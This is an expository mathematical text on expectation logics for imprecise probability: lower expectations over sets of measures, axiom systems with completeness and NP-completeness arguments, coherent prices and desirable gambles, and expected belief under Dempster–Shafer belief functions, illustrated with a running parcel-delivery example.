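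These figures make the method look somewhat better than it is, because both instances come from regions where random problems are easy. Nearly all random instances are satisfiable when there are few clauses per proposition, and nearly none are when there are many. The hard ones lie in between. For instances with 150 propositions and 12 probabilities, Finger and De Bona found the hard region at about 3.9 clauses per proposition, compared with about 4.3 for ordinary satisfiability with three-literal clauses. No polynomial bound is known on how many rounds column generation may take. Still, it does far better than translating the whole problem into a single propositional formula. Their version of that translation was almost impractical near the hard region with only six probabilities.

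The solver *psat-minisat* (2013), available on SourceForge, uses column generation. Klinov and Parsia extended the technique beyond propositional logic to a probabilistic description logic, a language for classes of things and the relations between them. For the likelihood language itself, the closest match is *Generalized probabilistic satisfiability through integer programming* (2015), which allows Boolean combinations of probability statements. It uses mixed-integer linear programming, where some unknowns must be whole numbers, a natural way to represent the either-or choices that "or" introduces.

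Another approach uses structure in the input. Ganian, Gründel and Wietheger (2025), in *Gateways to Tractability for Satisfiability in Pearl's Causal Hierarchy*, draw a graph with a point for each variable and a line between two variables that occur in the same term. They measure how close the graph is to a tree by its treewidth. For sets of linear probability inequalities over two-valued variables, they show that for any fixed bound on the treewidth, the running time is polynomial in the length of the input, with a degree that doesn't depend on the bound. Their algorithm works because a satisfiable input with low treewidth always has a model whose hidden random variables follow the shape of the tree. The algorithm can lay out that shape in advance, then solve a linear program of manageable size to find the probabilities or establish that there are none.

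This suits expectation formulas because additivity splits a large gamble into small terms. Suppose a depot serves a thousand households, and a formula bounds the expected number that receive something. The gamble is a sum of a thousand propositions, but the translation gives each its own likelihood term, so the formula adds no lines to the graph. By contrast, the statement that at least one household receives something has all thousand propositions in one term, so it joins every pair of them.

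## Lower expectation under a set of probability measures

Suppose the household cannot settle on one probability measure for the parcels and keeps several. A gamble then has a set of expected values, one from each measure. Its lower expectation, written e(γ) here, is the infimum of that set, and its upper expectation is the supremum. If there are finitely many measures, these are the smallest and largest expected values.

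The expectation language needs an operator only for lower expectation, e, because the upper expectation of X is minus the lower expectation of −X. It can express the upper expectation of γ as −e(−γ).

Lower expectations are not additive. In the bag of marbles with 30 red and 70 blue or yellow, a ticket that pays 10 on blue has lower expectation 0, since there may be no blue marbles. Likewise, a ticket that pays 10 on yellow has lower expectation 0. But someone who holds both tickets wins 10 unless the marble is red, so the pair has expected value 7 under every measure, and its lower expectation is 7. The two zeros come from different measures, because the bag cannot lack both blue and yellow marbles.

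### What characterises a lower expectation

Write E(X) for the lower expectation of X over a fixed set of measures. It has three properties.

- **Superadditivity:** E(X+Y) ≥ E(X) + E(Y).
- **Positive affine homogeneity:** E(aX+b) = aE(X) + b for all real b and all a ≥ 0.
- **Monotonicity:** if X is nowhere greater than Y, then E(X) ≤ E(Y).

Homogeneity fails for negative a because a change of sign turns the worst case into the best case. The upper expectation has the same properties, except that it is subadditive, so the first inequality is reversed.

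The statistician Peter Huber proved in 1981 that, conversely, any function E from gambles to numbers with these three properties is the lower expectation of some set of probability measures. The proof is short for a finite sample space. Let M be the set of all measures whose expected value for every gamble Y is at least E(Y). The lower expectation over M is never below E, so it is enough to find, for each gamble X, a measure in M under which X has expected value exactly c = E(X).

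1. The gambles Y with E(Y) > 0 form a convex cone, meaning that sums and positive multiples of them are again of this kind. This follows from superadditivity and homogeneity.
2. The gamble X − c is not in the cone, since E(X − c) = 0. By the separating hyperplane theorem, some linear function L, not zero everywhere, is non-negative on the cone and at most 0 at X − c.
3. By monotonicity and homogeneity, the cone contains every gamble that is positive at all worlds. So L never gives a non-negative gamble a negative value, and if we rescale it so that L(1) = 1, it is the expectation under some probability measure μ.
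4. For any gamble Y and any ε > 0, the gamble Y − E(Y) + ε is in the cone, so μ gives Y an expected value of at least E(Y) − ε. Since ε can be as small as we like, μ belongs to M. In particular it gives X at least c, and step 2 shows that it gives X at most c.

Other sets can have the same lower expectation as M. Adding a mixture of two members to a set doesn't change its lower expectation, because the expected value under the mixture lies between the expected values under the two members. Adding the limit of a sequence of members doesn't change it either. M is the largest set with its lower expectation, and it is closed (it contains such limits) and convex (it contains such mixtures). So every lower expectation corresponds to exactly one closed convex set of measures, and two sets have the same lower expectation for every gamble exactly when they have the same closed convex hull, where the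 hull of a set is the smallest closed convex set containing it.

With three worlds, we can draw each probability measure as a point in a triangle whose corners stand for certainty in one world. If the lower expectation E(X) is c, the whole set of measures lies on one side of the line where X has expected value c, and comes arbitrarily close to it. Different gambles give lines at different angles, and together these lines determine the closed convex hull of the set. Lower probabilities give only lines parallel to the sides of the triangle, because a nontrivial event contains one or two worlds, so a bound on its probability is a bound on the probability of a single world.

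### Two sets that agree on every event

Halpern and Pucella give two sets that differ along a slanted line. P1 contains the first three measures below, and P2 contains all four.

| Measure | w1 (one parcel) | w2 (two) | w3 (none) | Expected number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| μ1 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 5/3 |
| μ2 | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| μ3 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| μ4 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

In P1, each world has lower probability 0, because one of the measures gives it probability 0. Each pair of worlds has lower probability 1/3, because the largest probability any of the measures gives the remaining world is 2/3. Adding μ4 does not change these lower probabilities, because μ4 also gives no world more than 2/3. The two sets therefore have the same lower probability for every event, and hence the same upper probabilities.

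Yet e(p+q), the lower expectation of the number of parcels, is 2/3 in P1 and 1/3 in P2, so the formula 2e(p+q) > 1 is true in the first structure and false in the second. Every likelihood formula has the same truth value in both structures, because its truth depends only on the lower probabilities of events. No likelihood formula is therefore equivalent to 2e(p+q) > 1, so the expectation language is strictly more expressive than the likelihood language for sets of measures.

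The difference comes from the plus sign inside e. The likelihood language can add lower probabilities, but it cannot add the indicators of p and q before minimizing over the measures. The sum ℓ(p) + ℓ(q) is 1/3 + 0 in both structures. In the triangle, the measures that give no world more than 2/3 form a hexagon. P1 consists of three alternate corners of it, and μ4 is a fourth corner. The line where the expected number is 2/3 passes through μ2 and μ3 and separates μ4 from the third corner in P1.

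The lower probabilities in this example form a belief function, with a third of the total weight on each pair of worlds. The expected belief in p+q, computed from those lower probabilities alone by a Choquet sum, is 1/3. This equals the lower expectation under P2 but not under P1. So even when the lower probabilities of a set form a belief function, they need not determine its lower expectations. Halpern and Pucella's other example has the same structure but uses eighths, with lower probability 3/8 for each pair. These lower probabilities do not form a belief function, and the lower expectation of one gamble falls from 13/8 to 11/8 when a fourth measure is added to the set.

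### The axioms

The axiom system for sets of measures, AX-lp, keeps the propositional layer, the axiom Ineq and monotonicity (E5), and replaces the other expectation axioms with three new ones.

- **E6.** e(γ₁+γ₂) ≥ e(γ₁) + e(γ₂)
- **E7.** e(aγ + b·true) = a·e(γ) + b, for a ≥ 0
- **E8.** e(aγ + b·false) = a·e(γ), for a > 0

E6 is superadditivity, and E7 and E8 express positive affine homogeneity. Because lower expectation need not be additive, the axioms have to specify how constants and multiples behave inside a larger gamble.

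The axioms imply that the lower expectation of a gamble never exceeds its upper expectation. The gamble γ − γ is 0 everywhere, so e(γ − γ) = 0. By E6, e(γ) + e(−γ) ≤ e(γ − γ), so e(γ) ≤ −e(−γ), where −e(−γ) is the upper expectation of γ.

Under a single measure, the premise e(q∧¬p) = 0 was enough to prove that the expected number of parcels is at most twice the probability that something arrives. With a set of measures it is too weak, because it only means that the lowest probability of q∧¬p is zero, and other measures in the set may give it a high one. Suppose the courier's records are unreliable and the household keeps two measures. Under the first, w1 is certain. Under the second, the records are certain to show q without p. The first measure makes e(q∧¬p) = 0, and the second makes e(p) = 0. But p+q equals 1 under both measures, so e(p+q) = 1, which is more than 2e(p) = 0.

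The premise that works is e(¬q∨p) = 1. It means that the lowest probability of "if q then p" is 1, so every measure in the set gives it probability 1. The proof is as follows.

1. The gamble (p+q) − (q∧¬p) is nowhere greater than 2p. Where p is true, the left side is at most 2. Where p is false, both sides are 0.
2. By E5 and E6, e(p+q) + e(−(q∧¬p)) ≤ e(2p), and by E8, e(2p) = 2e(p).
3. The gamble −(q∧¬p) equals (¬q∨p) − true, because exactly one of q∧¬p and ¬q∨p holds at each world. By E7, its lower expectation is e(¬q∨p) − 1, which is 0 by the premise.
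4. By Ineq, e(p+q) ≤ 2e(p).

The term e(−(q∧¬p)) in step 2 is minus the *upper* probability of q∧¬p. If the records contain errors, the bound is off by at most the highest probability that any measure in the set gives to q∧¬p.

The corresponding axioms for likelihoods alone are much more complicated. In their earlier paper on upper probabilities, Halpern and Pucella looked for conditions on a function u from events to numbers that hold exactly when u is the upper probability of some set of measures. Conditions like inclusion-exclusion, which relate the values of a union, an intersection and their parts, are not enough. Their example has four worlds a, b, c and d, and a set of four measures under which {a,b}, {a,c} and {b,c} each have upper probability 1/2 and {a,b,c} has 3/4. If we raise the last value slightly and leave the others unchanged, the resulting function still satisfies every condition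 of this kind that they list, but it is not the upper probability of any set of measures.

A condition that does catch the error counts how often events cover one another. The three pairs together contain each of a, b and c twice, so twice u({a,b,c}) can be at most the sum of the three upper probabilities. That sum is 3/2, and so u({a,b,c}) is at most 3/4. The general condition, which Bernd Anger and Jörg Lembcke published in 1985, is that if a list of events, possibly with repeats, covers the whole space k times and the event A n+k times, then

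k + n·u(A) ≤ u(A₁) + … + u(Aₘ).

With u = 1 for the whole space, this characterises upper probabilities completely, and it becomes the central axiom of the 2002 logic.

The covering condition has a short proof in terms of gambles. If the events cover as described, the sum of their indicators is everywhere at least k plus n times the indicator of A. The inequality then follows from monotonicity, homogeneity and subadditivity of the upper expectation. The likelihood language has no term for the sum of indicators, so its axiom has to go directly from the premises to the conclusion. Halpern and Pucella call the expectation axioms much more elegant, although the expectation language is more expressive.

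### Completeness through coherent prices

The soundness of E5 to E8 is easy to check. The completeness proof cannot use the maximal consistent sets of modal logic, because some of them contain the infinite list e(q) > 0, e(q) ≤ 1, 2e(q) ≤ 1 and so on, and no structure satisfies every formula in that list.

So Halpern and Pucella again deal with one formula at a time and turn it into a system of linear inequalities. Under a single measure this was straightforward, because additivity reduced every term to the probabilities of atoms. But the lower probabilities of atoms don't determine e(p+q), so each gamble in the formula needs its own variable. The system must also ensure that these variables take the values of a single lower expectation. By Huber's theorem it would be enough to add every instance of the axioms, but there are infinitely many instances.

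Walley's coherence condition is the tool for this. We can read a lower expectation as the highest price at which someone will buy a gamble. The cautious household of the previous section would pay up to 0.40 for a bet on p, 0.10 for a bet on q, and 0.60 for a ticket p+q. Suppose instead that it would pay at most 0.45 for the ticket. No trader could exploit this, but the price is too low to be coherent, because the household would pay 0.50 for the two bets, which together pay exactly what the ticket pays.

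Formally, prices x₁, …, xₙ for gambles X₁, …, Xₙ are coherent if no package of purchases is worse than a single purchase, or a multiple of it, by some fixed positive amount at every world. That is, there are no i, no non-negative b₁, …, bₙ and no δ > 0 such that

Σ bⱼ(Xⱼ − xⱼ) + δ ≤ bᵢ(Xᵢ − xᵢ) at every world,

where the sum is over all j other than i. Taking bᵢ = 0 gives de Finetti's kind of sure loss, and bᵢ = 1 covers cases like the underpriced ticket.

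Every lower expectation is coherent. Conversely, Walley's natural extension theorem shows that coherent prices for some gambles can be extended to a lower expectation for all gambles. The price of a new gamble Y is the supremum of the numbers b for which Y − b is nowhere less than some combination Σ λⱼ(Xⱼ − xⱼ) of purchases of gambles Xⱼ at prices xⱼ, with non-negative λⱼ. This is the most that a person is already committed to paying for Y. If the household has prices only for p (0.40) and q (0.10), natural extension gives the ticket a price of 0.50.

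We can also apply natural extension to the lower probabilities that P1 and P2 share. They commit the household to pay 1/3 for the ticket, and no more, because the ticket's lower expectation under P2 is 1/3. The lower probabilities therefore don't determine the ticket's lower expectation under P1, which is 2/3.

It remains to reduce coherence to finitely many conditions. Let X₁ be one of the gambles in the formula and let Xₙ be the constant gamble *true*, whose price is 1. For X₁, coherence means that whenever

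b₂X₂ + … + bₙXₙ ≤ X₁ at every world,

where only bₙ may be negative, the prices satisfy b₂x₂ + … + bₙxₙ ≤ x₁. Each such condition is provable. E5 compares the two gambles, and E6, E7 and E8 take the left side apart. There are infinitely many lists of coefficients to consider, but those that meet the premise form a polyhedron, with one flat side for each atom and each sign restriction. A linear inequality holds throughout a polyhedron if it holds at the corners and along the unbounded edges, and there are finitely many of each. So finitely many instances of the axioms are enough for X₁, and the same goes for every other gamble in the formula.

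The resulting system has a solution exactly when the formula is satisfiable. A solution is a coherent list of values, which natural extension extends to a lower expectation. By Huber's theorem, this is the lower expectation of some set of probability measures. The rest of the proof is the same as for a single measure.

For example, the conjunction of 3e(p) = 1, 3e(q) = 1 and 2e(p+q) = 1 has a solution if the three terms are treated as unrelated variables, with values 1/3, 1/3 and 1/2. But one of the added conditions is e(p) + e(q) ≤ e(p+q), which would require 2/3 ≤ 1/2, so the system with the added conditions has no solution.

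A similar difficulty arose in the 2002 proof for upper probabilities, because the covering axiom places no limit on the length of the list of events. Halpern and Pucella proved that for any finite number of worlds some limit is enough, but their argument uses Ramsey theory and gives no value for the limit. The 2007 proof explicitly describes the instances it needs, although there may be very many of them.

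### Why satisfiability stays NP-complete

The problem is still in NP, even though a structure may contain infinitely many measures and evaluating e(γ) requires minimizing the expectation of γ over all of them. As before, it is enough to consider a conjunction of expectation inequalities and negated ones. Let γ₁, …, γₖ be the gambles that appear in it.

1. For each gamble γᵢ, choose a measure μᵢ under which its expected value equals the lower expectation. If the set only approaches this value without reaching it, some sequence of its measures converges to a measure that does reach it. Adding that measure to the set changes no lower expectation.
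2. Discard all the other measures. The lower expectations of γ₁, …, γₖ stay the same, so the conjunction is still true.
3. Write a linear system whose unknowns are the probabilities that each μᵢ gives to each atom. It has k equations requiring the probabilities to sum to 1, k² − k inequalities requiring that no other chosen measure gives γᵢ a lower value than μᵢ does, and one inequality for each conjunct.
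4. A system of r linear constraints that has a non-negative solution also has one with at most r positive entries, whose numbers are not too long. Here r is less than n², where n is the length of the formula, so at most n² worlds need positive probability.

In P1, for instance, the lower expectation e(p) = 1/3 is attained at μ2, e(q) = 0 at μ3, and e(p+q) = 2/3 at both. A formula that applies e only to p, q and p+q therefore has the same truth value in P1 as in {μ2, μ3}.

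To check a certificate, the computer calculates each gamble's expected value under each listed measure and takes the smallest. In their paper on upper probabilities, Halpern and Pucella conjectured that a single result explains why satisfiability is NP-complete for several measures of uncertainty, but did not find one.

### Acceptable gambles

The same logic can also be based on the gambles a person accepts, without assuming any probability measures at the start. Gillett and colleagues place three conditions on the set of acceptable gambles. Sums and positive multiples of acceptable gambles are acceptable, a gamble that never loses is acceptable, and the gamble that always loses 1 is not. The most a person will pay for a gamble X is then the supremum of the numbers a for which X − a is acceptable. Walley calls the function that assigns this price to each gamble a coherent lower prevision,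 and he proved that it is always the lower expectation of some set of probability measures. A person who satisfies the three conditions therefore prices each gamble as if by its lowest expectation over a set of measures, even if they have no view about probabilities.

In the expectation language, "γ is acceptable" becomes e(γ) ≥ 0. Wilson and Moral's logic is about whether accepting some gambles commits a person to accepting another. For finitely many premises γ₁, …, γₘ, accepting them commits a person to accepting γ exactly when (e(γ₁) ≥ 0 ∧ … ∧ e(γₘ) ≥ 0) ⇒ (e(γ) ≥ 0) is valid. Wilson later extended that logic to gambles with infinitesimal and infinite values, and proved it sound and complete for finite sets of premises.

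Suppose the household accepts two bets. Each loses 1 if no parcel arrives, but the first wins 1 if one arrives and the second wins 1 if two arrive. Together they win 1 if anything arrives and lose 2 otherwise. If w1, w2 and w3 are the only worlds, this is the gamble 3p − 2, so the household is committed to a lower probability of at least 2/3 for p. Gillett and colleagues use such steps as rules of inference, with one rule for combining gambles, one for scaling them and one for rewriting a gamble in an equivalent form. They prove completeness with convex cones. A gamble follows from a finite list of premises exactly when it is a sum of non-negative multiples of the premises and of the indicators of single worlds.

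The same sentences can be interpreted by a single probability measure, where a gamble is acceptable if its expected value is not negative, or by a lower prevision. Both interpretations validate exactly the same inferences. Each probability measure gives a lower prevision, so whatever follows for all lower previsions also follows for all probability measures. Conversely, whatever follows for all probability measures is derivable by the rules, and the rules are sound for lower previsions, so it also follows for all lower previsions.

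So someone who reasons only from acceptable gambles to acceptable gambles need not decide whether one measure or a set of them is correct. The choice matters once the language has negation, which Gillett and colleagues leave out. Under a single measure, a person who refuses a gamble must accept the opposite one, because if the first has a negative expected value, the second has a positive one. Under a set of measures, a person can refuse both. In P1, for example, an even-money bet that something arrives, 2p − 1, has lower expectation −1/3, and the opposite bet, 1 − 2p, has lower expectation −1, because μ1 makes an arrival certain. Halpern and Pucella's language has negation, and the formula (e(γ) < 0) ⇒ (e(−γ) > 0) is valid for single measures but not for sets.

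More recent work makes rejection a basic notion alongside acceptance. *Accept & Reject Statement-Based Uncertainty Models* (Quaeghebeur, de Cooman and Hermans, 2012) starts from the gambles a person accepts and the gambles they reject, and a gamble may be neither accepted nor rejected. *Conditioning Accept-Desirability Models in the Context of AGM-Like Belief Change* (Coussement, De Cooman and De Vos, 2025) develops a special case. A person is indifferent to a gamble if they accept both it and its opposite, and a gamble is desirable if they accept it and reject its opposite. The axioms require that the acceptable gambles and the desirable gambles each form a convex cone, that the zero gamble is not desirable, and that the sum of an acceptable gamble and a desirable one is desirable. Inference generalises Walley's natural extension. A person's statements commit them to the smallest model that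 contains the statements, and such a model exists unless some positive combination of accepted gambles is a gamble they reject.

The extra category matters when the lower expectation is exactly zero. Suppose every measure in the household's set gives "two parcels arrive" probability 0, and someone offers the household a free bet q that pays 1 if two parcels arrive. Then e(q) and e(−q) are both 0, so the lower expectations don't distinguish receiving the bet from giving it away. In an accept-desirability model, the household can find the free bet desirable, since it might win and cannot lose, and refuse to give one away.

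In betting terms, the upper expectation of a payoff is the lowest cost of covering it. Suppose a trader can buy or sell bets on p at 1/2, and nothing else is for sale. Someone who has to pay out p+q can cover this by buying two bets on p for 1 in total. No cheaper combination covers the payoff at every world, because the measure that makes w2 and w3 equally likely fits the price of p and gives p+q expected value 1. The lowest cost of covering p+q therefore equals its highest expected value among the measures that fit the prices.

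With finitely many worlds and bets, this equality is an instance of linear programming duality. Frongillo (2025), in *Minimax Duality in Game-Theoretic Probability*, studies when it holds for bets over many rounds. One player chooses a betting strategy and the other chooses the outcomes. The cost of covering a payoff is never less than its highest expected value among the measures under which the bets are not profitable on average. If the size of the bets is unrestricted, the two are equal exactly when neither player gains by moving second. Frongillo finds both sides of this duality in the letters of Pascal and Fermat. A player who needs to win two more even matches to collect 100 is owed 25. Pascal's reasoning yields a strategy that stakes 25 on the first match and the resulting 50 on the second. Fermat counted one favourable case in four, which also gives 25.

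### What the convex hull leaves out

Any two sets with the same closed convex hull satisfy the same expectation formulas. Suppose a coin's chance of heads is either 1/3 or 2/3, but we don't know which. We would naturally represent this with a set of two measures. But the set of all measures that give heads a probability between 1/3 and 2/3 has the same lower expectation for every gamble, and it includes the measure for a fair coin. So no formula in the language can express that the coin is surely biased in an unknown direction.

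Lower expectation also does not depend on whether a set includes its boundary. For example, if a set consists of all measures that give heads a probability above 1/2, heads is more likely than tails under every measure in it. But the lower probability of heads is exactly 1/2, so the formula 2e(h) > 1, where h stands for heads, is false.

How serious this is depends on what the set of measures is for. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* compares the set to a committee whose members each have a full set of opinions. On that view the two-member committee differs from the larger one, since nobody on it thinks the coin is fair. The entry represents a person's belief in a proposition by the set of probabilities that the members give it, which would be {1/3, 2/3} for the first committee and the full interval for the second. A lower bound discards this difference.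 If we instead start from acceptable gambles, as Gillett and colleagues do, nothing is lost, because the two committees accept exactly the same gambles and the set of measures only describes which gambles those are.

This defence works for accepting or refusing one gamble at a time, but it is less convincing for a choice among several. For example, a person might choose between a bet that pays 1 on heads, a bet that pays 1 on tails, and a certain payment of 0.55. The certain payment is best if the coin is fair, but not if the coin is biased either way, because one of the bets then has an expected value of 2/3. A rule that allows only options that are best under some measure in the set would therefore allow the certain payment for the larger set and exclude it for the smaller one.

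One remedy is to let people make statements about sets of gambles. De Cooman, Van Camp and De Bock (2023) study a theory that allows this in *The Logic Behind Desirable Sets of Things, and Its Filter Representation*. The theory generalises both desirable gambles and coherent choice functions. To call a set of gambles desirable is to state that at least one of its members is desirable, without saying which. Someone who knows that the coin is biased one way or the other can call the set containing h − 0.55 and ¬h − 0.55 desirable, because one of the two has a positive expected value, but someone who thinks the coin may be fair cannot.

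The expectation language has "or", but only between complete inequalities. The formula (e(h − 0.55) > 0) ∨ (e(¬h − 0.55) > 0), with the fractions cleared, is true only if one of the two bets is good under all the measures, and it is false for both committees. We want to say that under each measure one of the bets is good. De Cooman and colleagues obtain this by reasoning about an unknown set of desirable gambles, with the "or" applying to what the set contains. They show that the resulting inferences match those of a propositional logic, and that one can represent their models by simpler ones that contain no "or".

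## Expectation under belief functions

Lower probabilities do not always determine lower expectations, as the sets P1 and P2 show. They do when the lower probabilities form a belief function and the set of probability measures contains every measure that gives each event at least its lower probability. The statistician Arthur Dempster introduced belief functions in the 1960s, and Glenn Shafer developed them into a general theory of evidence in a 1976 book.

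### Masses, belief and plausibility

Suppose a neighbour tells the household that two parcels arrived. The household assigns probability 1/4 to her having counted them, 1/4 to her having seen the courier hand something over and guessed the number, and 1/2 to her thinking of another day. If she counted, the true world is w2. If she guessed, the household learns only that it is w1 or w2. If she has the wrong day, her report rules nothing out.

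A mass function records this by giving each set of worlds a non-negative number, with 0 for the empty set and a total of 1. Here the masses are 1/4 on {w2}, 1/4 on {w1,w2} and 1/2 on the set of all worlds. The mass of a set is the probability that the evidence shows the true world to be in that set *and nothing more*, so the mass on {w1,w2} favours neither w1 nor w2. Denœux (2018), in *Decision-Making with Belief Functions*, explains the idea with Shafer's comparison to a message whose meaning depends on a code picked at random with known probabilities.

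The belief in an event U is the total mass of the sets contained in U, and its plausibility is the total mass of the sets that overlap U. So belief is the probability that the evidence implies U, and plausibility is the probability that the evidence does not contradict U. The plausibility of U is 1 minus the belief in "not U".

| Event | Worlds | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| at least one arrives (p) | w1, w2 | 1/2 | 1 |
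| two arrive (q) | w2 | 1/4 | 1 |
| exactly one arrives | w1 | 0 | 3/4 |
| none arrives | w3 | 0 | 1/2 |

The beliefs in p and in ¬p add up to 1/2, because the mass on the set of all worlds supports neither. If all the mass is on single worlds, belief and plausibility are the same probability measure.

We can also define belief functions without masses, as the functions that give the empty event 0, give the whole space 1, and satisfy an inclusion-exclusion property. For two events it is

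Bel(U∪V) ≥ Bel(U) + Bel(V) − Bel(U∩V).

For a probability measure, the two sides are equal. For a belief function, the left side can be larger, since some mass may be on a set that lies inside U∪V but inside neither U nor V. Corresponding inequalities hold for three or more events. On a finite space, every belief function comes from exactly one mass function. We can find it by starting with the smallest sets and subtracting the masses of each set's proper subsets from the belief in that set.

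The inequalities for three events do not follow from those for two events. Suppose that there are three worlds, and that each pair has lower probability 3/8 and each single world has 0, as in Halpern and Pucella's example with eighths. Every inequality for two events holds, but the inequality for the three pairs fails, because it requires 1 ≥ 9/8. In terms of mass, each pair would need 3/8, for a total of 9/8, so the set of all three worlds would need −1/8.

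### Three ways to calculate an expected value

Halpern and Pucella give three definitions of the expected value of a gamble X under a belief function.

**Lower expectation.** A probability measure is compatible with a belief function if it gives every event at least the belief in it. Dempster proved that the belief in an event is its lowest probability among the compatible measures. We can therefore take the expected value of X to be its lower expectation, the lowest expected value of X among these measures. For any probability measure, the expected number of parcels is the probability of p plus the probability of q, so for a compatible measure it is at least 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4. The measure that gives w1, w2 and w3 probabilities 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2 is compatible and attains this value, so the lower expectation is 3/4.

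**Choquet sum.** Let x₁ < x₂ < … < xₙ be the values of X. The Choquet sum, which goes back to the mathematician Gustave Choquet in 1953, is

x₁ + (x₂ − x₁)·Bel(X > x₁) + … + (xₙ − xₙ₋₁)·Bel(X > xₙ₋₁).

With a probability measure in place of Bel, the Choquet sum is the ordinary expected value. If we draw a bar for each world, as wide as the world's probability and as high as the gamble's value there, the expected value is the total area. Adding up the area bar by bar gives the usual formula, and adding it up in horizontal layers gives the Choquet sum. In the example, the Choquet sum is 0 + 1·(1/2) + 1·(1/4) = 3/4.

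To compute the mass-weighted minimum, we multiply the lowest value of X on each set by the mass of that set and add the results. This gives 1/4·2 + 1/4·1 + 1/2·0 = 3/4.

The last two agree because the mass of a set counts towards Bel(X > xᵢ) exactly when the lowest value of X on that set is above xᵢ. The Choquet sum therefore multiplies the mass of each set by the lowest value of X on it.

The lower expectation agrees with them because, as Dempster proved, the compatible measures are exactly those we get by dividing the mass of each set among its own worlds. The expected value of X is lowest when the whole mass of each set goes to a world in that set where X is lowest, and this expected value is the mass-weighted minimum.

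For plausibility, we replace lower expectation with upper expectation, belief with plausibility and the minimum with the maximum. The upper expected number of parcels is 2, because each of the three sets contains w2. Given the neighbour's report, the expected number can therefore be anywhere between 3/4 and 2.

The lower expectation equals the Choquet sum for some measures that are not belief functions. In *n-Monotone exact functionals*, De Cooman, Troffaes and Miranda (2008) credit Walley with the result that inclusion-exclusion for two events is enough for this equality, and they extend the result to measures defined only on some events. *Properties of the core and other solution concepts of Bel coalitional games* (2026) uses the Choquet sum for expected payoffs in a theory of coalitional games.

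### What characterises expected belief

Expected belief is a lower expectation, so it is superadditive, positively affinely homogeneous and monotone. It also has two properties that some lower expectations lack.

Two gambles are comonotonic if neither rises from one world to another while the other falls. For example, p and q are comonotonic, since p is 1 at w1 and w2 and q is 1 only at w2, but p and ¬p are not. **Comonotonic additivity** means that E(X+Y) = E(X) + E(Y) whenever X and Y are comonotonic. It holds because two comonotonic gambles have a common worst world in any set. To find it, we take the worlds in the set where X is lowest and choose one of these where Y is lowest. If Y were lower at some other world in the set, X would have to be higher there, which comonotonicity forbids. So the minimum of X+Y on each set is the sum of the two minima. The gambles p and ¬p have different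 worst worlds, and their expected beliefs add up to 1/2, although their sum is 1 at every world.

**Inclusion-exclusion for gambles** generalises the property of events. Write X∨Y for the gamble that takes the larger of the two values at each world, and X∧Y for the one that takes the smaller. Then

E(X∨Y) ≥ E(X) + E(Y) − E(X∧Y),

and similar inequalities hold for longer lists of gambles.

Halpern and Pucella prove that these properties characterise expected belief. If E is monotone, positively affinely homogeneous and comonotonically additive, and satisfies inclusion-exclusion, then E is the expected belief for exactly one belief function. The proof defines Bel(U) as E's value on the indicator of U, and inclusion-exclusion makes Bel a belief function. Any gamble X with values x₁ < x₂ < … is the constant x₁ plus multiples of the indicators of the events X > x₁, X > x₂ and so on. Each of these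 events contains the next, so the indicators are comonotonic, and by additivity E(X) is the Choquet sum. Superadditivity need not be assumed because it follows from the other properties.

The beliefs in events also determine every expected value, because the Choquet sum uses only those beliefs and the values of the gamble. Two expected-belief functions that agree on indicators therefore agree on all gambles.

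These properties do not all hold in P1. The gambles p and q are comonotonic and have lower expectations 1/3 and 0, but the lower expectation of p+q is 2/3, not 1/3. The lower probabilities in P1 form a belief function, but P1's three measures and their mixtures are only some of the measures compatible with it. Some of the others give a lower expected number of parcels than any measure in P1.

An example in de Cooman and colleagues' paper shows how easily such a set arises. In terms of parcels, the household might know only that the expected number is at least 1, and keep every measure that fits. The lower probability of p is then 1/2, since two parcels and no parcels may be equally likely. The lower probability of q is 0, since it may be certain that exactly one parcel comes. These lower probabilities form a belief function with mass 1/2 on {w1,w2} and 1/2 on the set of all worlds. But the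 expected number under this belief function is only 1/2, so if the household replaces its set of measures with the belief function, it can no longer conclude that the expected number is at least 1.

If E is superadditive, inclusion-exclusion for gambles implies comonotonic additivity. The parcels illustrate the proof by de Cooman and colleagues. The larger of p+q and 1 is 1+q, and the smaller is p. Inclusion-exclusion gives E(1+q) + E(p) ≥ E(p+q) + 1, so E(p) + E(q) ≥ E(p+q). Superadditivity gives the reverse inequality, so the two sides are equal. For P1, the first inequality would require 4/3 ≥ 5/3, so its lower expectations violate inclusion-exclusion for gambles, although its lower probabilities satisfy it for events.

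### The axioms

The axiom system for belief functions, AX-bel, has the propositional layer, the axiom Ineq, monotonicity (E5) and positive affine homogeneity (E7 and E8). It adds an axiom for each of the two new properties:

- **E9.** e(γ₁∨…∨γₙ) ≥ Σ (−1)^(|I|+1) e(⋀ᵢ∈I γᵢ), where the sum is over all non-empty subsets I of {1, …, n}
- **E10.** e(γ₁+γ₂) = e(γ₁) + e(γ₂), whenever γ₁ = a₁φ₁ + … + aₘφₘ and γ₂ = b₁φ₁ + … + bₘφₘ, the φs are mutually exclusive, a₁ ≤ … ≤ aₘ and b₁ ≤ … ≤ bₘ

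The language has no symbols for the larger and smaller of two gambles, so ∨ and ∧ between gambles are abbreviations. Expanding them means rewriting both gambles over the same mutually exclusive formulas and taking the larger or smaller coefficient of each formula. E10 covers only comonotonic gambles of a form recognisable from the syntax, but this is enough.

We can use these axioms to prove that the expected number of parcels equals e(p) + e(q). The proof assumes e(¬q∨p) = 1, which means that two parcels cannot arrive unless at least one does.

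1. At every world p+q has the same value as (p∨q) + (p∧q), so E5 gives them the same expected value.
2. Over the mutually exclusive formulas "neither", "exactly one" and "both", p∨q has coefficients 0, 1, 1 and p∧q has 0, 0, 1. By E10, e(p+q) = e(p∨q) + e(p∧q).
3. Apply E9 to p∨q and ¬q∨p. Their disjunction is always true and their conjunction is equivalent to p, so 1 ≥ e(p∨q) + 1 − e(p). Hence e(p∨q) ≤ e(p).
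4. In the same way, E9 for q and ¬q∨p gives e(q) ≤ e(p∧q).
5. The reverse inequalities follow from E5, so e(p+q) = e(p) + e(q).

The conclusion is false in P1, where the premise is true. Step 2 is the one that fails there.

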